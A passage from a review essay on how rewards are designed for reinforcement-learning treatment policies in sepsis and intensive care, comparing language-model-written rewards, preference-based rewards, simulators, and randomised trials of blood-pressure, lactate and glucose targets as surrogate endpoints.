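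- The *competence* score is the correlation between the total reward and the improvement in the patient's measurements, minus a penalty for the doses.

They discard a candidate if another is better on at least one of the three scores and no worse on the others. They then choose the remaining candidate that is closest to the ideal on all three.

The survival score has the weakness medR was meant to remove. As printed, its formula penalizes any change from the admission SOFA, up or down, so a survivor who stays at 10 gets full marks while one who improves from 10 to 4 loses some. All three scores also describe patients only under the care their doctors gave them. A reward can correlate with survival because healthy patients have good measurements, without showing which treatment would make a sick patient healthier.

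For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained policies with different rewards and scored all of them by weighted importance sampling (WIS) on one common reward. The results for sepsis were:

| Reward used for training | WIS score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −55.5 to −53.5 |
| Survival | −45.3 | −46.5 to −44.0 |
| Combined | −17.7 | −18.9 to −16.6 |
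| Intermediate (SOFA) | −13.1 | −14.0 to −12.2 |
| Code by GPT-5 without medR's instructions | −28.7 | −31.1 to −25.8 |
| Survival reward divided among the steps by a language model | −17.9 | −18.9 to −17.1 |
| medR (better of two versions) | −12.4 | −13.1 to −11.6 |

Xu and colleagues describe medR's result as 77% better than the doctors'. By the same calculation, the SOFA reward's result is 76% better, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Most of the gain came from having a physiological reward at all, and the language model added little beyond SOFA, which doctors have used for decades. medR had a clearer lead in ventilation, where it scored −18.4 against −24.3 for the combined reward.

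The common reward is the weak point of this comparison. DeepSeek-R1, a language model not otherwise used in the experiment, wrote it, and Xu and colleagues do not include it in their paper. Scoring every policy with the same reward solves the problem of different units. But a language model asked for a clinical reward will probably choose measurements such as SOFA, lactate and blood pressure, which favors policies that learned from those measurements. The survival policy learned from a different reward, so its low score doesn't show that more patients would die under it.

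Under the sample reward, the potentials can add or subtract only about one point in total, and giving the highest doses of both drugs for a full 72-hour record would subtract 36 points, or about 26 after discounting. The doctors' score of −54.5 is lower than the sample reward can give, so DeepSeek-R1's reward must have a different form or a larger scale. Without that reward's code, readers can't tell how much of a better score comes from healthier patients and how much from smaller doses, if it penalises doses at all. Scoring the same policies on survival would have been a more useful test, despite the noise.

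Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy agreed with the doctors in patients who survived. For sepsis, medR's policy agreed in 27.7% of steps in survivors and 26.0% in all patients, including those who died. The survival policy agreed in 25.4% and 24.0%. Both policies agreed only slightly more often in survivors than in all patients, so medR's higher agreement in survivors mostly reflects that its policy is closer to the doctors' habits in general.

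The reward that a language model divided among the steps resembles InferNet's, described in the section on survival rewards. The model was given each patient's whole course, including the outcome, and divided a total of +15 or −15 among the steps it selected as decisive. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at credit assignment, because the policy trained on this reward agreed less with the doctors and because the model, given the outcome, tended to assign unfounded rewards and penalties throughout the stay. By their own measure, though, this policy did far better than the one trained on the undivided survival reward and about as well as the one trained on the combined reward.

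### CN-PR: preferences from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues use a language model to read doctors' notes rather than to write a reward formula. Their method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), starts with discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. These summaries contain information that a survival reward leaves out, such as whether a patient left the hospital in good health or dependent on dialysis.

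The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gives each stay one of five scores:

1. The patient died suddenly or early, possibly from something treatable.
2. The patient died after a long or unavoidable decline.
3. The patient survived with severe lasting damage or was near death at discharge.
4. The patient partly recovered.
5. The patient recovered well.

It also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment, which is hard to judge. In one published example, the excerpt describes a man with low blood pressure and heart disease who briefly needed norepinephrine, had two stents put in and went home. The excerpt never mentions an infection, but the model rated its relevance at 0.82.

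Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician in 72% of cases, and two clinicians gave the same score in 74%. The model therefore scores summaries about as well as clinicians do, but that doesn't make the summaries a good measure of how well a patient was treated. The doctor who writes a summary knows how the stay ended, and a patient with metastatic cancer may get a low score despite excellent care.

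Tan and colleagues turn the scores into preferences. If one stay has a score of 5 and another a score of 2, the first is the preferred one. A neural network then learns a reward for each step from the patient's state and treatment, so that preferred stays have higher totals. The link between totals and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, originally a way to rank competitors from pairwise contests:

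probability that A is preferred to B = e^(total of A) ÷ (e^(total of A) + e^(total of B))

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% with a lead of one point and 95% with a lead of three. Pairs count more in training if their scores are further apart and both summaries are relevant. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.2, while a pair one point apart with both ratings at 0.5 gets 0.25. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method doesn't require doctors to have acted well, because the program also learns from stays that went badly.

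Like a survival reward, the score is a single number for a whole stay, so the network must still infer how much each step contributed. Its input covers at most 72 hours, while the summary covers everything up to discharge. After training, Tan and colleagues clip extreme rewards and apply tanh to keep each one between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single steps, but not necessarily of whole stays. For example, two steps with rewards of 3 and 0 have a higher total than two steps with rewards of 1 and 1, but after tanh alone the totals are 1.0 and 1.5. In the test data, the order mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the average reward per step and the language model's scores. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients before training, the rewards had almost no relation to outcomes.

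### Results for death, organ support and shock

To compare CN-PR with other rewards, Tan and colleagues used the distance between actual and advised doses, as described in the previous section. Besides death, they looked at days alive without organ support in the first week, meaning without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. They also measured the time until shock resolved, defined as the start of 12 hours without vasopressors and with a MAP of at least 65 mmHg. The table gives the change in each result for every standard deviation of extra distance:

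| Result | CN-PR | Survival | SOFA-lactate | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | +62% | +65% | +65% | +36% | −1% |
| Days without organ support | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid given per step (mL) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor given per step (micrograms) | +4.9 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

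CN-PR is about as strongly associated with death as the survival and SOFA-lactate rewards, and it has the strongest associations with organ support and shock. Tan and colleagues suggest that its policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment, but they add that these associations don't show that following the policy would help.

The links in the last two rows may have a simpler explanation. Patients whose care differed most from CN-PR's advice got the most fluid and vasopressor, and by definition a patient on a vasopressor is still on organ support and still in shock. The earlier objection, that useless advice to give low doses can produce the same links, is therefore even stronger here than for deaths. Adjusting for how sick patients were at the start can't remove a link that comes from the definitions.

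The random policy confirms that the measure can produce such links. Its advice is worthless, but patients whose treatment was further from it came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.8 hours). Random doses are on average furthest from no treatment and from the maximum dose. Since doctors mostly gave little treatment, many of the patients whose treatment was furthest from the random advice were probably those who needed little.

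The reward and the test also overlap somewhat. The prompt tells the language model to consider where patients went after discharge and whether they still needed dialysis. The evaluation scores discharge destination separately, and CN-PR again did best on that score. It also counts dialysis as organ support. Tan and colleagues wanted to avoid testing each policy on its own reward, but they partly did so for these outcomes.

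They repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, using a version of the reward trained on the American data and new policies trained on the Dutch data. CN-PR again had the strongest links with organ support and shock, though its confidence intervals for organ support overlapped with those of the survival policy. Its link with death was slightly weaker than that of the survival and SOFA-lactate policies. This time, each standard deviation of distance from the random policy was also associated with 27% higher odds of death. The Dutch results show that the pattern isn't limited to one hospital, but a bias in the method would also appear in both datasets.

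CN-PR's reward is at least medically plausible. It penalises high doses in patients with a SOFA below 5, and in patients above 15 it is higher for moderate treatment than for almost none. The early policy that Riachi and colleagues criticised, by contrast, recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Still, the penalty for high doses in mild cases may have the same origin as that policy's error. If a patient with a low SOFA is on a lot of norepinephrine, the doctors may have seen something that the score doesn't capture, and the network could wrongly attribute what followed to the drug.

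### VentPilot: preferences from intensivists

VentPilot, published by Lee and colleagues in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings and incorporates the preferences of intensive-care doctors. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), they developed it on data from 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting to make the groups comparable.

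No patient in either group received treatment guided by VentPilot. Nonalgorithmic notes that doctors may agree with the program more often when a patient is easy to manage, and that they may have chosen a setting for reasons the data don't capture. A separate estimate of the policy's return also favoured VentPilot over the doctors, but it is measured in units of the system's own reward, so it does not confirm the gain in ventilator-free days. All these figures are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the doctors' preferences contributed.

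## Simulated patients, where the true outcome is known

With simulated patients, researchers can run a policy and compare each patient's outcome with the reward. Most clinical studies never do this. In a table of earlier work, Frost and colleagues mark studies of sepsis, ventilation, chemotherapy and breast-cancer screening as "Retrospective evaluation only".

### Tumour growth that did not count

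Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained a program to schedule abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment removes the cancer cells that are sensitive to the drug and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that the sensitive cells recover and hold the resistant ones back. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused the drug when prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value, and resumed it when PSA returned to its starting value. Xie and colleagues call this rule AT50.

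The simulator has one equation for sensitive cells and one for resistant cells, with parameters fitted to the PSA records of 32 patients. Every 28 days, for up to 65 months, the program decides whether to treat, but it must treat at the start and whenever PSA is at or above its starting value. Each month before the cancer progresses earns one point, so the total reward is the time to progression itself rather than a proxy for it, although someone still has to define progression.

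An earlier study of a different prostate-cancer treatment had counted progression only when the tumour grew during treatment. Xie and colleagues tested a version of this definition that requires the tumour to be at least 20% above its starting size and still growing after a month on the drug. Suppose the starting size is 100. During a break from treatment, the tumour measures 95 at one visit, so the drug can stay off, and 125 at the next. This doesn't count as progression, because the patient was off the drug. Treatment then restarts and the sensitive cells die back, so the tumour is smaller a month later, which doesn't count either. Progression is counted only when resistant cells make the tumour grow despite the drug. Treating as little as possible postpones this by keeping many sensitive cells alive.

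The program learned to do exactly that. In all three training runs its policy averaged 53.79 months without progression, the same as a fixed rule that withholds treatment whenever permitted. For their main experiments, Xie and colleagues therefore counted progression at the first visit with a tumour 20% above its starting size, whether or not the patient was on the drug. They trained a new policy with this reward:

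| Treatment rule | Months without progression, counting growth only on the drug | Months without progression, counting all growth |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 52.60 | 29.58 |
| Learned policy | 53.79 | 50.35 |

The figure for continuous treatment stays the same because those patients are never off the drug. AT50 loses almost two-thirds of its lead over continuous treatment. Under the stricter definition, 28% of patients progress more than three months sooner on AT50 than they would on continuous treatment, compared with 0.2% on the learned policy. The learned policy treats patients in about as many months as AT50 does, but its courses are shorter and there are twice as many of them.

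We can't tell from the simulator which definition is better. A tumour that grows during a break may still respond to the drug, so the stricter definition may be too harsh. Xie and colleagues answer that the patient still has a tumour large enough to count as progression under treatment. Neither definition includes death.

A simulator can also calculate the reward from the true tumour size while the policy sees only PSA. When Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings, the learned policy's average fell from 50.35 months to 32.96. With these errors, a tumour 20% above its starting size can give a PSA reading just below the starting value, so the rule that forces treatment to restart doesn't apply. A policy trained with such errors reached 44.49 months. Researchers using hospital records would have to calculate the reward from the same faulty readings, and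 the drop in performance would be harder to see.

### Keeping patients alive without curing them

*Preparing for the next pandemic* (Cockrell, Larie and An, 2022) uses a simulator of severe inflammation during an infection that tracks immune cells and the molecules they release across a grid representing the lining of the blood vessels. Every six hours, the reinforcement learning program can raise or lower the levels of six of these molecules. A simulated patient recovers when total damage falls close to zero and dies when it passes 80% of baseline health. Without treatment, 61% recover within 21 days and 39% die.

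Recovery earns up to 1,000 points, fewer if it comes late, and the penalty for death is about 1,000. Cockrell and colleagues wanted to penalise early deaths more than late ones and "not penalize prolongation of life (albeit in a diseased state)". But under the printed formula for death, 0.999^step − 1000, the penalty is always between 999 and 1,000 points and grows very slightly the longer the patient lives. The time limit has a larger effect, because a patient who is still ill on day 21 gets no final reward or penalty, which is about 1,000 points better than dying. A policy can therefore gain about as much by postponing a death past day 21 as by turning an unresolved illness into a quick recovery.

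Some treated patients reached day 21 neither healed nor dead, which never happened without treatment. Cockrell and colleagues describe the policy as giving them "life support". In the evaluation, the researchers counted these patients as recovered only if their damage was below 600, a level from which simulated patients always healed. By that measure, 90 of 100 patients recovered. The evaluation was therefore stricter than the final reward, and a policy that only kept patients alive would have done badly in it.

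The program also received an intermediate reward at each step, equal to the fall in total damage minus a penalty for the amount of intervention. Before discounting, the falls add up to the starting damage minus the final damage. Since recovery means damage below 100 and death means damage above 8,160, this sum differs by about 8,000 points between recovery and death, four times the difference in the final reward. In a hospital, an intermediate reward that large could easily outweigh the reward for survival. There is little risk of that here because the simulation defines death as a high level of damage.

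In some simulators, the same vital signs determine both the reward and whether the patient dies. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes a sepsis simulator with four vital signs, each low, normal or high. A patient dies if at least three are out of range, and goes home when at least three are normal and all three treatments are off. The reward depends on how many are out of range. A policy that does well on this reward will nearly always keep patients alive, but only because the simulator's rules make abnormal vital signs the cause of death.

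### MedGym's smoothed SOFA

MedGym's sepsis task has no deaths. Every simulated stay lasts 96 hours, and the reward at each moment is:

reward = −(smoothed SOFA) − λ × vasopressor dose

Wang and colleagues build the score from oxygen saturation, bilirubin, the coma scale, urine output and vasopressor dose. They leave out clotting because too many values are missing. An S-shaped curve smooths each threshold. The program accumulates this reward over time, so it can't avoid a penalty by making fewer decisions. A separate safety measure records how long lactate stays below 4 mmol/L.

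Policies that could choose the time of their next decision had a lower average SOFA than policies with fixed times, but they kept lactate in the safe range for less of the time. For policies trained for individual patients, SOFA fell from 6.41 to 6.20 and the safe time from 97.5% to 96.0%. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, SOFA fell from 7.23 to 7.16 and the safe time from 91.5% to 88.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy comes from a single training run, so they only hint that a better SOFA can come with worse lactate. Neither SOFA nor lactate shows whether more patients would live.

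A second MedGym task, for acute low blood pressure, gives 1 point when MAP is between 65 and 80 mmHg and less outside that range. It subtracts up to 0.8 for vasopressors and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above 2. Before the lactate penalty, a patient with a MAP of 55 on no drug scores 1 − (10 ÷ 12.5)², or 0.36. If only the maximum dose can bring the pressure to 65, the score with treatment is 0.2. The program then scores higher at that moment by leaving the pressure at 55, unless treatment also lowers lactate by more than about 0.3 mmol/L.

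Average pressure is a poor check on such a policy, because readings that are too high offset readings that are too low. With flexible timing, the policy trained on all patients together kept average MAP at 75 mmHg, well inside the target, but MAP was at least 65 mmHg only 54% of the time.

### Survival and intermediate rewards compared directly

On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, Choudhary and colleagues tested five learning methods with the survival reward alone. Each program started with no knowledge and treated simulated patients until its results settled:

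| Method | Simulated patients needed | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 105,000 | 79% |
| Q-learning | 286,000 | 84% |
| Soft actor-critic | 324,000 | 83% |
| Deep Q-network | 242,000 | 86% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 387,000 | 86% |

Q-learning reached about 84% survival after training on about 17 times as many patients as the records behind the simulator contain. Random treatment achieved 78%, and the best possible policy 88%. This is strong evidence that a survival reward makes learning slow. Choudhary and colleagues included no intermediate reward, so their results don't show whether one based on SOFA would speed up learning. The benchmark includes the average measurements for each state, so other researchers could add such a reward and still judge the resulting policies by survival.

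Direct comparisons exist for other tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model to work up invented emergency cases. Before choosing an action, the model could request findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each request. One version learned only from the final score, while another also earned credit for each request that reduced uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition. Murphy and Saenz judged both versions by the final score alone.

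The version with credit for questions scored higher in three training runs and did better on moderately serious cases. Training on the final score alone often taught the model to act after a single question, which worked for common cases but failed in some dangerous ones. The finding about dangerous cases is tentative because the diagnostic test set had only two dangerous cases. In a dosing task, too much credit for questions led the model to ask too many.

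Murphy and Saenz's intermediate reward also has an advantage over SOFA. Because the true condition is known in simulation, the simulator can calculate exactly how informative each answer was, which isn't possible for a lactate reading in a real patient. In Shirali and colleagues' simulator, putting too much weight on ordinary intermediate rewards led to worse results than rewarding survival alone.

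*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) compares ways of handling a delayed outcome, using simulated participants in a 36-week exercise programme. Potential-based shaping alone did no better than sending messages at random. Adding a learned division of the weekly reward among individual decisions made it better than random, but the gain was small unless the messages had a strong immediate effect on step counts. Intermediate feedback appears to help most when the treatment quickly changes something measurable that leads to the final outcome.

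### Sure cures in simulators built from records

GYMIC, an older sepsis simulator, uses a neural network trained on hospital records to predict a patient's next 46 measurements from the earlier ones and the treatment. Its reward combines the familiar SOFA and lactate terms with a large final reward for discharge or penalty for death. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) reports that some treatments occurred only a few times in the records and always ended well, so in GYMIC they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery.

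Such streaks are common in small groups. If a treatment has a true mortality of 20% and doctors give it to three patients, all three will survive about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With 20 patients, the chance that all survive is about 1%. A program that searches hundreds of combinations of patient state and dose will find many in which every patient survived by chance.

GYMIC's developers proposed a further penalty for high doses. Liventsev and colleagues consider it necessary but call it confirmation bias, because it builds into the simulator the belief that low doses are better. The penalty also addresses the fault poorly, because a rare low dose that happened to end well is still simulated as always curing the patient, and a high dose that really saves lives loses reward.

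Choudhary and colleagues dealt with the same problem by requiring at least 20 recorded uses of a treatment in a state. When they lowered the limit to five, survival under the best policy rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% in the records, and the average stay grew from 11 steps to 25. They suspect that the policy relied on rare treatments that had ended well by chance. When they removed treatments at random to check this, the policy's results varied more than those of the standard version. Both versions used survival as the reward, so choosing a better reward would not have prevented this.

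But a higher limit doesn't remove confounding. If doctors give high vasopressor doses to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, simulated patients will deteriorate after high doses, even if the simulator was built from thousands of examples. Running a policy on a million simulated patients makes the estimate of its survival rate very precise but doesn't correct this error.

### Physiology written as equations

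A simulator built from equations doesn't need to infer a drug's effect from doctors' habits, but someone has to specify that effect. Liventsev and colleagues give an extreme example in Virtu-ALS, a program for teaching emergency care. If a student departs from the official protocol, the program records a mistake and doesn't carry out the treatment, so training a policy on it couldn't reveal that the protocol is wrong.

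MedGym combines both approaches. Wang and colleagues wrote equations for how organs affect each other, then trained a separate neural network on each patient's record to correct them. In the sepsis equations, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output. The equations leave out blood pressure, so they include no benefit from vasopressors. Fluid raises blood oxygen, lowers lactate and increases urine output, with no direct harm. Unless the learned corrections outweigh this, the best policy is to give as much fluid as the task allows and no vasopressor, even before the reward subtracts anything for the dose. Each network has little data to learn from, because its patient received only one course of treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such records can't confirm how the patient would have responded to a different one.

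In their equations for the low-blood-pressure task, by contrast, vasopressors raise blood pressure, and too much fluid congests the circulation and impairs the lungs and kidneys. The same reward could therefore favour opposite treatments in the two simulators.

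## Randomised trials of treating to a blood pressure, lactate or other physiological target

Randomised trials can measure effects that the builders of a simulator have to assume, such as what a vasopressor does to a patient besides raising blood pressure. Researchers randomly assign some patients to a higher target, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a clear difference in deaths can be attributed to the treatment. The trials below did not involve reinforcement learning, but they test the assumption behind intermediate rewards, that a treatment which improves a physiological measurement also helps the patient.

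### What a surrogate endpoint has to do

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in place of how patients feel or whether they survive. It is attractive in a trial, as in a reward, because it can show a difference with less data. In *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) calculate that 110 patients per group are enough to detect a one-point difference in how far SOFA changes, while detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 per group.

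In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy before it can replace the real outcome. In plain words:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment die as often as those who didn't.

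Researchers usually defend an intermediate reward with the third condition: patients with high lactate or low blood pressure die more often. The fourth is much harder to meet. Take an invented trial of a drug for septic shock, with 1,000 patients in each group and a MAP of 65 mmHg as the target:

| Group | Reached the target | Deaths among them | Stayed below it | Deaths among them | All deaths |
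|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| New drug | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 360 (36%) |

In both groups, patients who reached the target died much less often than those who didn't. The drug brought 200 more patients to the target. At the death rates seen under usual care, 800 × 20% + 200 × 50%, or 260 patients, would have died in the drug group. Instead 360 died, because the drug also did harm that blood pressure doesn't measure. The fourth condition fails because patients at the target died in 30% of cases with the drug and 20% without it. A program that earned a point for each patient at the target would still choose the drug.

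A learning program also needs more from a surrogate than a trial does, because a trial compares two treatments, while the usual sepsis program chooses among 25 treatments and the surrogate has to rank them all correctly.

### A drug that raised blood pressure and mortality

*Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality* describes a real trial, run from June 1997 to April 1998, that was close to the invented one. It tested the experimental drug 546C88, which blocks nitric oxide synthase, the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. In sepsis the body makes too much nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels. Researchers gave 797 patients with septic shock either the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Patients could enter if their MAP had been below 70 mmHg for half an hour despite fluid, or if they needed a vasopressor to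 keep it at 70.

The drug raised blood pressure as expected, according to the review *Vasopressor Therapy*. But 59% of the patients who got it died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early and published it in 2004. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*, which gives these figures, attributes most of the extra deaths to failure of the heart and circulation, possibly because the drug narrowed the vessels too much.

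Blood pressure is roughly the flow of blood multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If a drug raises resistance by half and the heart then pumps a fifth less blood, the pressure rises by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). A MAP of 60 becomes 72, even though the organs get less blood. Earlier studies had found this pattern. *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock* reports that a drug of this kind raised pressure and lowered the heart's output, more so at higher doses.

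In one of those studies, patients also needed 40% less norepinephrine. That reduction would take a dose of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute to 0.09, which lowers the original SOFA score by one point, and the score doesn't count 546C88 itself. Both a MAP reward and the circulation part of a SOFA reward could therefore have favoured the drug.

No sepsis program in use selects 546C88, and the harm from that drug doesn't show that norepinephrine is harmful. The more relevant trials used ordinary vasopressors and varied only the blood pressure target.

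### Higher and lower pressure targets

Three trials compared a higher target with a lower one:

| Trial | Patients | Targets (mmHg) | Pressure reached (mmHg) | Deaths by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM (2014) | 776 adults with septic shock | 80–85 or 65–70 | 85–90 or 70–75 | 43.8% or 42.3% |
| 65 trial (2020) | 2,600 people aged 65 or older | Usual care or 60–65 | 73 or 67 | 43.8% or 41.0% |
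| OPTPRESS (2025) | 518 people aged 65 or older with septic shock | 80–85 or 65–70 | Mostly 80 or more after 8 hours, or somewhat above 70 | 39.3% or 28.6% |

*High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) reports SEPSISPAM, a French trial. The main outcome was death by day 28, which occurred in 36.6% of patients with the high target and 34.0% with the low one. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio (the relative risk of dying at any moment) runs from 16% lower to 38% higher with the high target, so the trial rules out neither a modest benefit nor a modest harm. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, patients with the high target stayed on vasopressors for 4.7 days, compared with 3.7 for the low target, and 6.7% developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 2.8%.

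One result favoured the high target. Among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, 31.7% of those on the high target needed dialysis or a similar treatment in the first week, compared with 42.2% of those on the low target. Their kidneys may be used to higher pressure. The difference in dialysis didn't lead to a difference in deaths, so a reward that counted kidney function could favour a different target for these patients than one that counted only survival.

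In the 65 trial, doctors in British intensive care units aimed for a mean arterial pressure of 60 to 65 mmHg in half the patients and treated the others as usual. The lower target reduced the median total vasopressor dose by a third, from 26.4 to 17.7 mg of norepinephrine equivalent. Mortality was 2.85 percentage points lower with the lower target (95% confidence interval, 6.75 points lower to 1.05 points higher). After adjustment for the patients' condition at the start, the confidence interval only just excluded the possibility of no effect. About half the patients had septic shock.

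OPTPRESS gave the clearest result. It assigned older patients in 29 Japanese hospitals to a higher or lower mean arterial pressure target for up to 72 hours (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025, *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients*). Doctors in both groups added vasopressin early to keep norepinephrine doses down. The higher target led to 10.7 more deaths per hundred patients (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 18.9). Patients with long-standing high blood pressure did not benefit from it either, in contrast to the kidney result in SEPSISPAM.

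The investigators stopped OPTPRESS early because the interim results suggested harm. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that trials stopped in this way tend to exaggerate the effect. The interim analysis covered 300 patients, but more than 200 others had joined by the time it was ready, so the final figure doesn't rest only on the data that led to the stop. A difference of ten deaths per hundred patients still seems too large to take literally, because SEPSISPAM used the same targets and found a difference of less than two per hundred by day 90.

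Taken together, the trials tend to favour lower blood pressure targets. *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock*, a meta-analysis from before OPTPRESS, found that a higher target raised the relative risk of death by 12% in patients with sepsis (95% confidence interval 2% to 23%). Prescott and colleagues, also without including OPTPRESS, calculated that a lower target reduced the relative risk of death by 11% in patients aged 65 or older.

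In hospital records, by contrast, patients with higher blood pressure die less often. Nielsen, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in an abstract for the *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, studied 5,922 admissions of patients who had been on vasopressors for at least six hours. The records came from MIMIC-III, the database used to train many of the sepsis programs. Mortality was lower among patients whose MAP stayed consistently above 65, and also among those who stayed above 60 or 55. One of the researchers worked for a drug company, but the pattern could arise without bias on their part, because only 3% of patients never dropped below 65 and their circulation was probably the easiest to support. Programs trained on MIMIC-III learn from the same misleading pattern.

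Low blood pressure can still be dangerous. Prescott and colleagues explain that below about 60 mmHg, blood flow to the organs falls along with the pressure. *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, a 2026 paper, notes that studies have repeatedly linked low pressure to kidney injury and death, and that doctors use MAP to decide on fluids and vasopressors. No one has randomly assigned patients to a MAP of 45. The lower group in the 65 trial averaged 67, so the trial provides little evidence about patients who spend days at 60. The case for a lower limit is strong, but it rests on physiology and observation, and the exact limit is uncertain.

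### Lactate as a target and as a guide

Jansen, van Bommel and colleagues (2010), in *Early Lactate-Guided Therapy in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, studied 348 patients in the Netherlands with a lactate of at least 3 mmol/L. In one group, doctors measured lactate every two hours for eight hours and tried to lower it by 20% each time. In the other group, doctors didn't see lactate results after the first. In hospital, 33.9% of the lactate-guided group died, compared with 43.5% of the other group. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067), but it was statistically significant after adjustment for baseline differences.

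Surprisingly, lactate fell about equally in both groups. If the treatment saved lives, it did so without lowering lactate more than ordinary care did, perhaps because a value that stayed high prompted doctors to look for another problem. A reward for falling lactate would have scored the two groups about the same and missed any survival benefit.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK (2019) compared lactate with a much simpler measurement, *capillary refill time*, which is the number of seconds colour takes to return to a fingertip after a doctor presses it until it turns pale. In 424 patients with septic shock, doctors tried for eight hours either to bring refill time down to three seconds or less, or to bring lactate to normal or lower it by 20% every two hours. By day 28, 34.9% of the refill group and 43.4% of the lactate group had died. SOFA after 72 hours was also a point lower in the refill group. Prescott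 and colleagues combined the deaths with those from a smaller trial and estimated an 18% lower risk of death with the refill target (confidence interval from 35% lower to 4% higher).

Part of the explanation may be that capillary refill can respond to treatment within ten minutes, whereas lactate takes longer and may stay high after blood flow has recovered. Doctors who keep giving fluid until lactate is normal can therefore give too much. A reward for falling lactate has the same weakness, because lactate may not fall until several steps after the treatment that lowered it. But ANDROMEDA-SHOCK had no group without a target, so it can't show that treating to lactate is worse than using no target.

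ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) compared a refill-based protocol with usual care in 1,467 patients. Its main result was a *win ratio*, for which the researchers compared each patient in one group with each patient in the other, first on death, then on time spent on organ support if death didn't settle it, and then on length of stay. Prescott and colleagues report a ratio of 1.16, or 116 wins for the protocol for every 100 losses, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.33. Most of the advantage came from organ support. The protocol won 26.4% of the comparisons on that measure and lost 21.1%, compared with 19.1% and 17.8% on death.

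The win ratio is relevant to designing a combined reward because it puts death first without requiring a decision on how many days of organ support equal one death. The protocol also included several other tests, so the trial supports its approach to bedside decisions more than it supports capillary refill as a target.

In a Zambian trial that Prescott and colleagues cite, doctors followed an early treatment protocol that relied on vital signs and the pressure in the neck veins. Patients got a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared with 2.0 under standard care, and 48.1% died in hospital, compared with 33%. By contrast, 18 mostly small trials tested giving more fluid only when a measurement showed that the heart was likely to respond to it, for example because it pumped more when a nurse raised the patient's legs. Dialysis became about a quarter less common with this approach,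 and deaths may have fallen too.

### Glucose, where the better average was worse

NICE-SUGAR (2009) is the largest of these trials, with 6,104 intensive-care patients. High blood glucose is associated with higher mortality, and an earlier trial in a Belgian surgical unit had found that strict control with insulin saved lives. NICE-SUGAR compared a glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL, close to the normal range, with a target of 180 mg/dL or less.

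Average glucose was 115 mg/dL on the strict target and 144 on the looser one. But 27.5% of patients on the strict target had died by day 90, compared with 24.9% on the looser one, or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe low blood sugar, which can injure the brain, occurred in 6.8% of patients on the strict target and 0.5% on the looser one. The trial doesn't prove that these episodes caused the deaths. Still, a reward based on average glucose would have favoured the strict target, and so would a reward for keeping glucose within the range seen in healthy people.

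### SOFA as an endpoint in 87 trials

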